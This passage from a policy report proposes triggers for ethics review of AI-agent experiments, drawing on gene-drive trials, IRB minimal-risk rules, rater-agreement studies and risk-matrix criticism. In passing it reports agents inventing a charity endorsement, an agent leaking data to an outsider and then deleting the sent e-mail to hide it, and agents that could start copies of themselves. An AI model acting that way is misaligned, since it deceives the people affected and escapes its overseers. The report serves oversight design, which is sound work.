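Real drives are slower, because the copying sometimes fails and mosquitoes can become resistant. But in the model, releasing a tenth as many mosquitoes delays the outcome by only three or four generations, so a small release of a gene drive eventually has much the same effect as a large one. For this reason, GeneConvene suggests thinking of gene-drive trials as a continuum of expanding releases rather than as separate phases.

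According to WHO, scientists broadly agree that field tests of modified mosquitoes should begin with sterile or otherwise self-limiting males, because researchers can control the effects by halting releases. They also broadly agree that tests of gene drives should begin under physical confinement. Target Malaria, a research consortium that develops modified mosquitoes, reports that regulators have since approved some self-limiting mosquitoes for release.

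Reviewers can apply the distinction to agents by asking what happens when the team does nothing. If an agent's login expires every night unless somebody renews it, the agent stops by the next morning when the team forgets about it. A scheduled job that e-mails hall owners every Monday continues until somebody remembers to stop it. An agent that can start copies of itself is closest to a gene drive, so starting with one copy is a weak safeguard, just as releasing fewer mosquitoes is. Teams could bring most experiments into the self-limiting group by setting an expiry date on every login, job and account the agent uses. This takes little effort and still works on weekends when nobody is watching.

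An operator can stop most agents by revoking their credentials, such as passwords and access keys, but there is no similar way to stop a gene drive from spreading. Revoking credentials doesn't undo what an agent has already done, so being able to stop an agent this way is a reason to lower its grade for reach but not for reversibility.

Expanding in stages also suits agents, but a company can replace the model behind an agent between stages, while a mosquito strain stays roughly the same. If the concert team writes to five hall owners, finds no problems, and then writes to five hundred with a new model, the first stage is weak evidence about the second. The team should repeat the small stage after any change of model or tools.

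### Asking a community

Researchers can't get consent from everybody a mosquito might bite, so WHO calls for individual consent only from people who take part in the research, for instance by giving blood samples. For everyone else in the area, researchers are supposed to explain the trial publicly, answer questions and seek the agreement of the community as a whole, usually through its leaders or existing institutions.

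It isn't always obvious which community to ask. In November 2016, voters in Monroe County, which includes the Florida Keys, supported a trial of Oxitec's mosquitoes in a non-binding referendum. Voters in Key Haven, the neighbourhood where the company planned to hold it, rejected it. The county as a whole had more to gain from a successful trial, but Key Haven would have lived with it first. Releases began in 2021 elsewhere in the Keys.

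Some of the people an agent affects belong to a group that can be consulted beforehand. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView could have discussed the persuasion experiment with their members before it began, and an open-source project can decide whether to accept changes from agents. If moderators agree and post a notice before the agent's first comment, members can stay away. It would then be reasonable to treat members like users who accepted general terms (level 2 on the proposed consent scale), although people who never saw the notice would have a fair complaint.

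Other people have no such representative. Hall owners in different towns share no council, and a trade association that agreed for them would probably do so without its members ever having discussed it. Public posts also spread, so a forum's permission doesn't cover someone who is named in a post but has never visited the forum.

### Minimal risk in US research

The Common Rule, the main set of US rules on research with people, sorts studies by the risk to the people studied. It protects those people and might not cover others whom an agent affects.

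A study has "minimal risk" if the harm or discomfort expected from it is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. If a study has minimal risk and uses methods on a published list, one experienced member of an ethics board can review it. Otherwise the full board usually has to meet. Minimal risk is also one of the conditions for letting researchers proceed without subjects' consent.

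The comparison with daily life is useful for agents because it gives a reason not to review an ordinary enquiry to a hall. It works less well as a trigger for review, because it depends on what harm a team anticipates, and the people who ran AI Village presumably didn't anticipate that their agents would invent an endorsement from a charity. The definition also leaves open whose daily life to use, and an unexpected message that is routine for a journalist could frighten somebody in hiding. Ethics boards interpret the definition differently.

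The definition of minimal risk is based on the risk to each subject and does not include reach, so writing to ten people or to ten thousand can be minimal risk. This makes sense for a laboratory study, where the number of volunteers limits the number of subjects, but an agent has no such limit.

Some studies are exempt from most of the rules. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults, such as having them play an online game or divide a small sum of money with somebody else. The intervention has to meet all these conditions:

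- It is brief, harmless and painless, and doesn't physically invade the body.
- It is unlikely to have a significant and lasting bad effect on the subjects.
- The researchers have no reason to think that subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing.
- The subjects agree to it beforehand. If the study will mislead them about its purpose, they have to agree to that too.

The exemption also sets conditions on how researchers handle the data. In effect, it combines reversibility and consent, because subjects soon recover from a brief intervention that does no lasting harm, and requiring prior agreement excludes people who never volunteered. A study in which the concert agent haggles for fifteen minutes with each of forty volunteers who know the plan would probably qualify. The Reddit persuasion experiment wouldn't have qualified, because its subjects hadn't agreed to take part.

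"Brief" refers to the subject's time. The rules don't set a number of minutes or cover how long the researchers' equipment runs, so an agent could run for a month and still give each volunteer a brief intervention. An exemption for agents would also need to limit how long the agent runs between checks, because a long run gives it time to contact people who aren't volunteers.

US officials recommend that researchers not decide whether their own study is exempt, because they have a conflict of interest. A university could do the same with agents by having someone outside the team confirm a low grade, which might take ten minutes for a simple set-up.

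The definition of a research subject is the hardest part to transfer. In most cases, somebody becomes a subject when a researcher obtains information about them by interacting with them and then analyses it. If the concert team studies how hall owners respond to an AI agent, the owners are probably subjects, and an ethics board may have to consider them. They probably aren't subjects if the team sends the same e-mails only to measure how well the agent books halls, even though they lose the same amount of time. A rule that triggered review based on what the agent can do would treat the two studies alike.

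## Whether different raters give the same grade

If someone outside the team has to confirm a low grade, whether the experiment goes to review shouldn't depend on who that person is. No study has tested whether people agree when they grade whole agent experiments. The nearest evidence comes from grades for single tools and tool calls, and from ethics boards.

### One reviewer and a draft

Waghmare and Sufi compared the draft labels in their registry with a reviewer's ratings. They chose 150 of the 536 tools, including every tool with a draft label of R1 (restorable) or R2 (compensable). The reviewer left two payment tools unrated because he lacked evidence about how they worked. Of the other 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were higher and 6 were lower.

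| Draft label | Tools rated | Same | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2, compensable | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

These numbers don't measure agreement between independent raters. Sufi himself was the reviewer, and an AI proposed the ratings for 139 of the tools, which he then approved in batches. AI also helped draft the registry. Waghmare and Sufi planned an experiment with three raters but didn't run it.

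The 51% match rate also depends on the choice of tools. The sample has few R0 tools, although they make up 62% of the registry and mostly kept their label. If each class counted in proportion to its size in the registry, the match rate would be about 74%.

The table is more informative than either percentage because it shows that labels at the two ends of the scale mostly stayed the same on a second labelling, while labels in the middle mostly changed. A rule based only on whether a tool changes anything would have treated 141 of the 148 tools the same way under both sets of labels, but a rule that allowed restorable actions and stopped compensable ones would have treated only 110 the same way. This makes sense because a rater can often tell from a tool's description that it changes something, but the description rarely specifies who can restore the earlier state or whether an outsider will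 see the change first.

### Labels from the tools' makers

A university could avoid most of this work by relying on the tools' makers. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, has four optional yes-or-no labels that describe a tool's behaviour. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the project's blog, explains that each label defaults to the worst case if the tool's maker leaves it out.

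| Label | What it tells an agent's software | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't change anything | No |
| Destructive | A change may destroy something, as opposed to only adding to it | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call does no further harm | No |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside people or systems | Yes |

None of these labels covers compensation, meaning whether a later step can make up for an action, how much that step costs and how long it remains possible. If one hall lets customers cancel a booking for £20 and another never lets them cancel, the booking tools for the two halls could still have the same four labels.

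Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels into their own classes to see how often the two systems agree. A read-only tool becomes R0, and any other tool that deals with outsiders becomes R4. Of the remaining tools, the destructive ones become R3 and the others R1, so nothing becomes R2. The translation differed from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools whose labels they could verify.

The missing R2 class accounts for only 13 of these differences. In 81 cases, the translation gave R4 and the registry gave a lower grade, largely because the translation treats every change involving outsiders as irreversible. Ten tools that the registry puts in R4 had labels that made them read-only, which is a more worrying error for a trigger. The registry is a draft, so some of these ten may be mistakes in the registry.

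Many labels also contain no information. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted the labels on 98,291 published tools in July 2026. Makers had filled in the destructive label for 65.8% of the tools, but it means something only if the tool isn't read-only, which left 12.9% of the tools with a meaningful label. Only 3.1% of the tools declared a destructive operation. The real share could be much higher, because the count relied on makers' declarations and no tools were tested.

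The Model Context Protocol post warns that makers can also lie, since a tool labeled read-only can still delete files. A reasonable rule would let a maker's label raise a grade but never lower it. Makers have little reason to call a harmless tool destructive, though a team should ignore labels that are merely defaults.

### Agreement between AI judges

Raw agreement can be misleading when most cases are easy. Suppose two raters each choose 10 of 100 experiments at random to send to review. They will still agree on about 82, because both let most experiments through. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two raters agreed on 91 experiments, alpha would be only about 0.5. For ordered grades, a version of alpha treats a gap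 of three levels as worse than a gap of one.

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, used this version to test a scale for the harm an agent does when an attacker manipulates it:

- L0: no harm.
- L1: the agent tried something harmful, but a control blocked it.
- L2: a reversible action that affected only the user.
- L3: an irreversible action that affected only the user.
- L4: the effect reached another party or shared data.
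- L5: the action widened somebody's privileges, for example by giving them access to a file.
- L6: a chain of harmful actions that escalated.

A rule-based scorer graded recorded runs of agents in a simulated office, using a table of what each tool does. Three AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then graded 188 of the runs from a plain description of what the agent did. Alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.91 among the three models and 0.92 with the rule-based scorer included. Researchers usually consider values above 0.8 reliable.

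This result is less impressive than it looks because the sample was fairly easy to grade. Half of the runs were harmless, and 79 of the 94 harmful ones were at L4, with none at L1 or L2. The models mostly had to tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent sent something to an outsider. With no runs at L2, the study can't show whether the models would agree on reversible actions that affect only the user. This gap matters because Waghmare and Sufi's labels were least stable for restorable tools. The models also graded actions that had already happened, whereas a reviewer has to grade a plan.

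All three models gave L4 to every escalation chain, but there were only three chains. In each, the agent sends data to an outsider and then deletes the sent e-mail. Owiredu-Ashley calls the L4 grades a blind spot, but the instructions may be partly responsible, because the models were instructed to score the single worst outcome. Sending data outside is L4 and deleting an e-mail is L3, so the deletion doesn't make the worst outcome any worse. The models may have taken both steps into account and applied a different definition of escalation.

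The deletion matters for review because it hides the leak and gives the agent more time before somebody stops it. A grade based only on the worst step would not reflect this.

### Agreement between people

People seem to agree less than these models when the question calls for judgement. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three people read 156 scenarios and decided whether an agent should act, ask, make a request or refuse. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.437. It rose to 0.543 when they only had to decide whether the agent should act, so they agreed more about whether to intervene than about why. Their confidence ratings didn't show who was right. One person rated their confidence 5 on 155 of the scenarios, while another averaged 3.3.

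Training and narrower questions probably help raters agree. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2026), expert raters with training and detailed guidelines marked which steps of an agent's task were harmful. They reached 0.82 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The labelling took over 200 hours in total. A review office couldn't spend nearly that long on each plan, but it could train its staff once.

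*AgentBoundary* (2026) asked people to rate how helpful an agent was and how risky its tool calls were, each on a four-level scale. Pairs of raters gave the same helpfulness score 49.6% of the time and the same risk score 91.5% of the time. These are raw percentages, so agreement on risk could be high just because most calls were harmless. Counting scores one level apart as agreement raises the risk figure only to 91.7%. Nearly all the disagreements about risk were therefore by two levels or more, and these are the most likely to change whether an experiment goes to review.

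### Why 0.8% of calls and 21.5% of tools can both be irreversible

Two figures on reversibility seem to contradict each other. Claude rated 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample as apparently irreversible, while 21.5% of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are in R4.

Most of the gap could come from how often agents use each tool. Suppose the concert agent has five tools, and only the one that sends e-mail is irreversible. If one of the agent's 125 calls in a day sends an e-mail, then 20% of its tools are irreversible but only 0.8% of its calls. Anthropic's sample makes this effect stronger because it draws individual calls at random, so coding agents that repeatedly edit files contribute many of them. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls.

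Weighting by use doesn't always lower a share. In Stein's data on published tools, it nearly doubled the share of action tools.

The two figures also come from different ways of rating. The registry grades a tool by the most serious thing it can do, so the SQLite command that changes data is R4 even if an agent uses it to correct one spelling mistake. Claude rated what each call appeared to do in its context. It was the only rater, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying data by hand. They could check its work on the related question of whether a human was involved in a call. Claude was nearly always right when it answered no, but sometimes wrong when it answered yes. Its errors about reversibility may not cancel out either.

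Claude also scored each call's risk from 1 to 10. Anthropic gave it no fixed criteria for the levels and treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing calls. A trigger couldn't use such scores, because a cut-off at 6 means little without a definition of that level.

Neither study measured the share of agents that have at least one irreversible tool, which is the figure that matters for a trigger. A team that picked ten tools at random from the registry would have a 91% chance of getting at least one in R4. Teams don't choose tools at random, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a rule based on reversibility alone would send most agents with more than a few tools to review.

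### How ethics boards rate the same procedure

The evidence on how consistently human reviewers grade research is discouraging. For *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned 188 chairs of US ethics boards and asked them to rate the same procedures on a healthy 11-year-old as minimal risk, a minor increase over minimal risk, or more than a minor increase. Under US rules, a board can't approve a study in the highest category unless it offers the child a direct benefit.

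The last column below, calculated from the survey's counts, gives the chance that two randomly chosen chairs who picked a category picked the same one. If chairs had picked categories at random, the chance would be 33%.

| Procedure | Minimal | Minor increase | More than minor | Two chairs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumbar puncture with sedation | 3% | 12% | 82% | 72% |
| One blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% | 70% |
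| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% | 48% |
| Confidential survey about sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% | 37% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% | 36% |

As with the registry, people agreed most at the ends of the scale. For the skin test, two chairs were barely more likely to agree than by chance, and a study using the test could be allowed at one hospital and forbidden at another.

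Shah and colleagues suggest two causes, a lack of data and ambiguous terms. A lack of data may explain the disagreement about the skin test, because nobody had measured how anxious it makes children. But the question about the drug study fixed the risk of death at 1 in 100,000 and ruled out other side effects, so the chairs had no reason to disagree about how dangerous the study was. Shah and colleagues point out that a child runs about the same risk of death on one car trip across town in rush hour. Some chairs may not have known that, but the regulations also don't define a "minor" increase.

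A written definition didn't remove the differences between chairs. Most chairs (62%) said they relied a great deal on the official definition of minimal risk, and they were more likely than chairs who rarely used it to put a blood draw in a higher category. Chairs aged 60 or over were more likely than those under 50 to put several procedures in a lower category, a difference that can't come from the procedures themselves.

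The chairs in the survey judged short descriptions alone, by telephone, and a full board that can question the researchers might do better. Their answers are also from 2002 and concern children, for whom the rules are stricter. Still, the severity grade proposed earlier seems open to the same disagreement, since "slight" and "serious" are no more exact than "minor". Reach should be easier to grade consistently, because two people who know an agent's cap on messages can do the same multiplication.

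### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

When two raters give different grades, they may disagree about what an agent can do or about what the grade means, and each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy.

In Waghmare and Sufi's review, an AI recommended R0 for a browser's search tool because it missed an option that saves the results to a file. Anyone could correct that error of fact by reading the tool's documentation. Teams can settle other questions of fact by experiment, such as whether an undo command still works after a colleague has made changes.

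No experiment can settle whether an incidental notification counts as disclosure, such as the e-mail the shared calendar sends the hall owner about a new event. Two raters can agree on every fact and still give different grades, one choosing R1 because the team can delete the event and the other R4 because an outsider has received a message. Waghmare and Sufi admit that the boundary needs clearer guidance, but their rules support the first rater. The proposal to count anything an outsider would notice supports the second. Raters would agree under either rule, so high agreement wouldn't show that an institution had picked the better one.

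Before it relies on any scale, a university could check whether its raters disagree about the facts or the definitions. Two people would separately grade the same 50 past experiments, using the same sheet of facts about each agent's tools, limits and recipients. Any disagreement must then come mostly from the definitions, and the university can write a ruling on each disputed case and use the case as an example. If the raters disagree only when they gather the facts themselves, the form that teams fill in needs better questions. Raters should also be able to answer "don't know" instead of guessing, as Sufi did for the two payment tools.

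The most important result of such a test is whether the raters agree on whether to send the experiment to review. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) has three AI models grade each tool from 1 to 5 and calls in a person only if their grades are at least two levels apart. That saves time when labeling thousands of tools, but it would be the wrong test for a review trigger. If experiments at level 4 and above go to review, grades of 1 and 3 both mean no review, but grades of 3 and 4 lead to different decisions.

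## Turning the grades into a review trigger

A profile contains several grades, but a trigger has to produce one decision, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the grades. Two rules that both look reasonable can rank the same two experiments in opposite orders.

Suppose a university grades reversibility, reach and consent from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most worrying. An agent that could publish a stranger's private address gets 5, 1 and 5, because publication can't be undone, would harm only one person, and would happen without that person's consent. Another agent gets 3, 3 and 3. Most people would want a reviewer to see the first agent first, but multiplying the scores, a common way of combining them, ranks it second, with 25 against 27.

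### A single ladder

One way to avoid combining grades is to merge the criteria in advance, by ranking the kinds of action an agent can take from harmless to dangerous and setting a threshold for review. Owiredu-Ashley's seven-level scale of harm is one such ranking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes another, with twelve classes of action. It begins with reading data (A1) and rises through drafting, changing internal records, writing to outsiders (A7), limited transactions such as blocking a card (A8) and moving funds (A9). The highest class is creating other agents or giving them credentials (A12).

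A ladder is easy to check, because a bank can compare the classes with the permissions its computers already enforce. But a single order has to reflect several criteria. Hsu and colleagues say that reversibility organises their ladder, yet they call writing to outsiders "hard to reverse" and put it below limited transactions, which they call "partially reversible". That order makes sense if a blocked card matters more than an e-mail, but then they have ranked these classes by consequence instead of reversibility, and a reader can't tell where else they have done so.

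Grade A7 covers both a greeting to a willing colleague and a message that reveals the drummer's address. To distinguish such cases, Hsu and colleagues record six further facts about each agent, including how sensitive its data is and how many parties it can affect. A decision that depends on those facts is again based on a profile rather than a single grade.

### Adding and multiplying

Adding grades together lets a good grade on one criterion make up for a bad one on another. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, describes a score with three weighted parts: how much a change could affect, how unusual it is, and how much of it the tests miss. Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1 and the weights are equal. A familiar, fully tested change that affects every device scores 0.33 overall, while a change that scores 0.6 on every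 part scores 0.6 overall.

That may well be right for a network, where routine updates often should go everywhere. It is harder to defend when the parts of the sum describe different people's interests, because a stranger whose address gets out is no better off if nobody else's did. In the survey, a change must also pass a policy check and a verification step, so the sum doesn't decide alone.

Multiplying is more common, but it puts the two agents above in the wrong order. The address scores 5 × 1 × 5 = 25 and the middling agent scores 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Adding gives 11 and 9, the order most people would want, but only because of how the university happened to number its levels. The table shows four numberings that all keep the five levels in the same order, which is the only information a grade contains.

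| Numbers for the five levels | Sum, address | Sum, middling | Product, address | Product, middling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 11 | 9 | 25 | 27 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 33 | 12 | 256 | 64 |
| 1, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 17 | 18 | 64 | 216 |

If the scales start at 0, the address scores 0 whatever its other grades, because its reach is so low. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists this among the faults of such scores and also points out that scales with different steps can't be meaningfully combined. One step on the reach scale proposed earlier means ten times as many people, while one step on the consent scale might be the difference between a user and a counterparty. Adding the grades treats these steps as equal.

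*Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), which is about computer security, suggests relabelling the levels with letters so that nobody thinks B times C means anything. In medicine, *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) discusses a score that multiplies ratings for severity, occurrence and detection. It warns that multiplying can give too much weight to middling ratings, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk. The scores of 27 and 25 are an example of this.

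*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the best-known criticism of risk matrices, which are tables that assign a priority based on ratings of how often something happens and how bad it is. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones.

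Agents' access may follow a similar pattern, since some mass mailings do little harm to each recipient, while a private message could ruin the person who receives it. But Cox's result is about frequency and severity, so it doesn't automatically apply to reach and consent.

A reviewer with real estimates can, however, multiply measured quantities, such as the probability and the loss in the earlier formula for when a review is worthwhile.

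Some schemes put more precise numbers on the levels, but that doesn't solve the problem. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, rates irreversibility at 0.80 for an external message, 0.90 for a committed payment and 0.70 for deletion when the data can be restored. These are default values for users to override, not measurements. Reading and searching get 0.00, so they never give rise to a claim. That may be acceptable to an insurer, but a web visit that carries private data in its address would also get 0.00.

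### The highest grade, or a veto

Taking the highest grade needs no arithmetic and works well within one criterion. The consent grade already does this by recording the worst-placed person the set-up can affect. To compare grades across criteria, somebody has to decide which levels match, for instance whether an irreversible effect (R4) is as high as a reach of more than 10,000.

The rule also triggers too many reviews. Nine of the twelve access profiles proposed earlier have the top grade on at least one criterion, including the profile for sending mail to twenty testers who agreed to receive it. Adding criteria makes this worse. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates agents on twelve dimensions with three tiers each. If agents had a one-in-five chance of reaching the top tier on each dimension, and the dimensions were independent, 93% of agents would reach it on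 at least one.

A veto lets one criterion force a review by itself. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets limits on how independently AI may write, defend and attack software, using five criteria:

- consequence, or how bad a mistake would be
- reversibility
- time-criticality, or whether a competent person has time to check
- verifiability, or whether something independent of the model can check the result
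- adversarial exposure, or whether an attacker can influence what the model sees

An agent can have full autonomy only when the action is easy to reverse, its consequence is low, there is a good independent check, and exposure to attackers is low. High consequence or low reversibility alone means a person must approve each action, provided there is time for an informed decision. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion because an error that can be undone is only a setback.

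The written rule allows an irreversible action to go ahead without individual approval if the action is urgent and a good independent check exists, but elsewhere Ghanem says that actions taken at machine speed must be reversible. Mismatches like this are easier to find by trying every combination in a table than by reading the prose.

Irreversibility alone is a poor trigger for reviewing experiments on live services, because almost all of them send something. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) uses stakes, reversibility and affordances (design features such as a lasting memory) to decide how closely to monitor an agent. It lists sending communications as irreversible and scheduling as low-stakes, so an agent that sends meeting invitations is both. On its summary page, the organisation says that each factor raises the need for monitoring but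 gives no rule for combining them. If irreversibility alone triggered review, the meeting scheduler would be reviewed despite its low stakes.

Consent does much better. A veto on levels 4 and 5 (strangers and bystanders) flags all seven high cases among the twelve profiles and none of the five low ones. This is a strong argument for giving consent the largest role, although the result partly reflects how the cases were chosen.

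If the veto depended only on consent, asking a stranger a trivial question would count the same as leaking someone's address. The veto would also miss an agent that gives medical advice to 5,000 people who signed up for it. Consent can determine whether many experiments need review, but other facts have to determine how long the review should be.

### Severity, capability and safeguards

The drummer example is an argument for including severity, because without it a message that reveals her new home can have the same profile as one that wastes ten seconds. The argument against is that people can't grade severity reliably in advance. Cox notes that nobody can categorise it objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and the ethics-board chairs described earlier disagreed widely about what counts as a "minor" increase in risk. A team would also be grading the harm its own study could do.

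A way round this is to ask for facts that usually go with grave harm. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for judging agents' behaviour, separates how bad an action's direct harm is from the conditions under which the agent acts, such as scale, oversight and reversibility. Its example of harm is an amount of money, with a transfer of $500,000 rated above one of $500. A team can state an amount like that beforehand. Three questions would cover many of the worst cases:

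- Could the agent reveal private information about an outsider, such as a home address or a medical record?
- Could it publish claims about a named person?
- Could it make or carry out a decision about somebody's safety, health, job, home or income?

A "yes" to any of the three questions would count in the trigger, and the reviewer would assign the full severity grade later. The questions will miss some harms. For example, the false endorsements that AI Village's agents e-mailed to charities would get a "no" on all three, because the agents sent them privately and the claims were about an organisation.

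Capability would make a weaker review trigger. A threshold based on a named model is hard to dispute, but it can miss older models that do serious damage, as happened in the July incidents. A capability grade would also send a harmless search to review because a new model ran it. It seems better to keep the earlier proposal, which uses capability only to deny some models credit for isolation. Any change of model should also reopen the grades, since Hsu and colleagues treat a model change that can alter an agent's behaviour as a reason to withdraw earlier assurance.

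Safeguards are the hardest of the three to place. If the trigger ignores them, teams have no reason to add any, but if it credits them all, teams have an incentive to list precautions nobody has tested, and the same precaution may be counted twice. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a risk model for financial firms, scores an agent's impact from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5. Its example of the highest impact is an agent that can write to a trading system without human confirmation. The lack of confirmation therefore raises the impact score as well as the autonomy score.

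The proposal here is to count a safeguard only if it removes an ability from the agent. A mail server that delivers only to twenty listed addresses counts, because the agent can't write to anyone else. An approval button doesn't count, because its value depends on the person pressing it. Similarly, when an agent needs approval for every important action but the logs show that people approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify it as an agent that acts without approval.

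The reach grade already depends on the longest gap between human checks, but the reviewer has to judge whether the person checking would recognise a problem.

A careful team with excellent monitoring unfairly gets the same trigger as a careless one, but the careful team's review should at least be quicker because it will have the answers ready.

### A decision table

A decision table lists combinations of facts and gives an outcome for each. *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four tiers by stakes and reversibility: act, act and notify, ask for approval, and forbid. In its examples, sending non-critical e-mails is in the "notify" tier, sending external communications on a user's behalf needs approval, and affecting third parties without their consent is forbidden. An unrequested e-mail from the concert agent to a hall owner fits all three, so a table has to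 specify which outcome applies when tiers overlap.

Bahidika also applied a table of severity and autonomy to 177 recorded AI incidents. The table forbids all 41 severe cases, whatever their autonomy, but Bahidika later writes that 15 of them, which had low autonomy, would only have led to a notification. Readers can see this contradiction because the table is written down. The exercise can't show whether the tiers would work in advance, because it based severity on harm that had already happened.

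The table below is an illustration proposed for this report. No institution uses it and nobody has tested it. An experiment that can affect only its operator (level 0) is exempt. For any other, the university counts three warning signs:

- It can affect strangers or bystanders (level 4 or 5).
- It can affect more than 1,000 people.
- The answer to one of the three questions about grave harm is "yes".

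| Warning signs | All effects R0 to R2 | Any effect R3 or R4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Register | Register |
| One | Register | Short review |
| Two or three | Short review | Full review |

To register an agent, a team files one page on its tools, limits, recipients and dates, and names someone who can stop the agent. The team can start once a person outside it has checked the page. In a short review, one trained reviewer reads the plan and replies within a few days. A full review involves several people, including one who understands agents and one who speaks for those affected, and they can ask for a trial run. If a team doesn't know the answer to a question, the university uses the stricter answer.

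Hsu and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for banks. A self-reported description is meant to take little enough effort that every agent can have one, and only the riskier agents need testing by the bank or an outsider.

Consider three invented experiments, each of which sends messages and so has irreversible effects (R4):

1. An agent haggles over the price of a concert with 40 volunteers who know the plan. There are no warning signs, so the team registers.
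2. An agent e-mails 300 hall owners to ask about student discounts. The team plans no concert and wants to see how owners answer an AI. The owners are strangers, which is one sign, so it gets a short review.
3. An agent answers e-mails for a charity that advises tenants. The trial involves eight tenants who don't know about it, and the mailbox contains their addresses. The tenants are strangers to the experiment and the agent could reveal where they live, so it gets a full review.

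The next table compares the outcomes with the other rules. The sums and products use levels of reversibility, reach and consent numbered upwards from 1.

| Rule | 40 volunteers | 300 hall owners | 8 tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ladder, without the six extra facts | A7 | A7 | A7 |
| Sum | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Product | 20 | 75 | 25 |
| Highest grade | Top | Top | Top |
| Decision table | Register | Short review | Full review |

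The ladder and the highest grade give all three the same result. The sum and the product both put the hall owners above the tenants, because there are 300 hall owners and only eight tenants. Adding severity as a fourth factor, with 1 for slight and 3 for grave, raises the tenants' product only to 75, which ties with the hall owners'.

Teams can also see what would change the outcome. If the charity removes the addresses from the mailbox, the tenants' experiment needs only a short review. If the hall team actually intends to book a hall and the agent says it is an AI, the grade for effects on the owners moves to level 3 and the team only has to register.

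Counting signs gives the three equal weight. That is a judgement, and a university could reasonably count the question about grave harm twice. But each sign has only two values, so nobody has to assume that a step on one scale equals a step on another. One extra sign never takes an experiment from registration to full review, so the table also meets a condition that *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* credits to Cox, that a small change shouldn't move a case straight from the lowest class to the highest.

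The table exempts two of the twelve earlier profiles, registers three, and sends three to short review and four to full review. It was built with those profiles in view, so this result is no evidence that it works on others. The table is harshest on public posting. An agent that can post any text on the open web could write about a named person and could affect strangers, which counts as two signs even if it only posts a routine question on a programming forum. The team can avoid this by having a person post the text, but the treatment of public posting is probably the first thing to loosen if full reviews pile up.

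Adding rows could fix such cases, but *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* notes that very fine classes make the classifier a burden to maintain, while coarse ones block safe actions. The design it describes checks a list of forbidden actions, then a list of permitted ones, and passes everything else to a person. A review office could likewise send experiments that fit no row to a person.

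### What too many reviews cost

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a university runs 200 agent experiments a year, of which 100 are exempt, 60 are registered, 30 get a short review and 10 get a full one. If registration takes ten minutes of staff time, a short review two hours and a full review twenty, the total is 270 hours a year. Moving 15 experiments from short to full review would double that total. Giving all 100 non-exempt experiments a full review would take 2,000 hours, which is more than one full-time job, not counting the teams' own time and the weeks they wait.

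A wider trigger can also stop fewer bad experiments. Suppose that 10 of the 200 would go badly wrong and that 8 of those are among the 40 that get some review. Reviewers who catch 80% of them stop 6.4 on average. If all 100 get a full review, all 10 bad ones are among them, but the reviewers have to catch at least 64% to do as well. They might not catch that many if they are tired from reading dozens of harmless plans each term.

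People who see too many permission prompts start approving them without reading, which software designers call approval fatigue. Ghanem argues that approving every action at high volume catches fewer errors than setting firm limits and inspecting a sample afterwards. The argument relies on research into people who monitor reliable machines, whereas reviewing research plans is slower and more varied. It is still a reason to register many experiments and inspect a random few, to save reviewers' attention.

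Hsu and colleagues suggest detecting reviewer fatigue by measuring how long approvals take, how often reviewers change or reject a proposal, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. The planted errors are harmless, and somebody intercepts them before they take effect. A review office could use these measures too, for example by adding an invented plan with a known flaw to its pile every few months. If a committee approves that plan in four minutes, it is reviewing too many plans or reviewing them too quickly.

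### Splitting a project to stay under a threshold

Any threshold gives teams a reason to stay just below it. A team that wants to e-mail 3,000 hall owners could split the work into three studies of 1,000, each with one warning sign instead of two, and get three short reviews instead of a full one.

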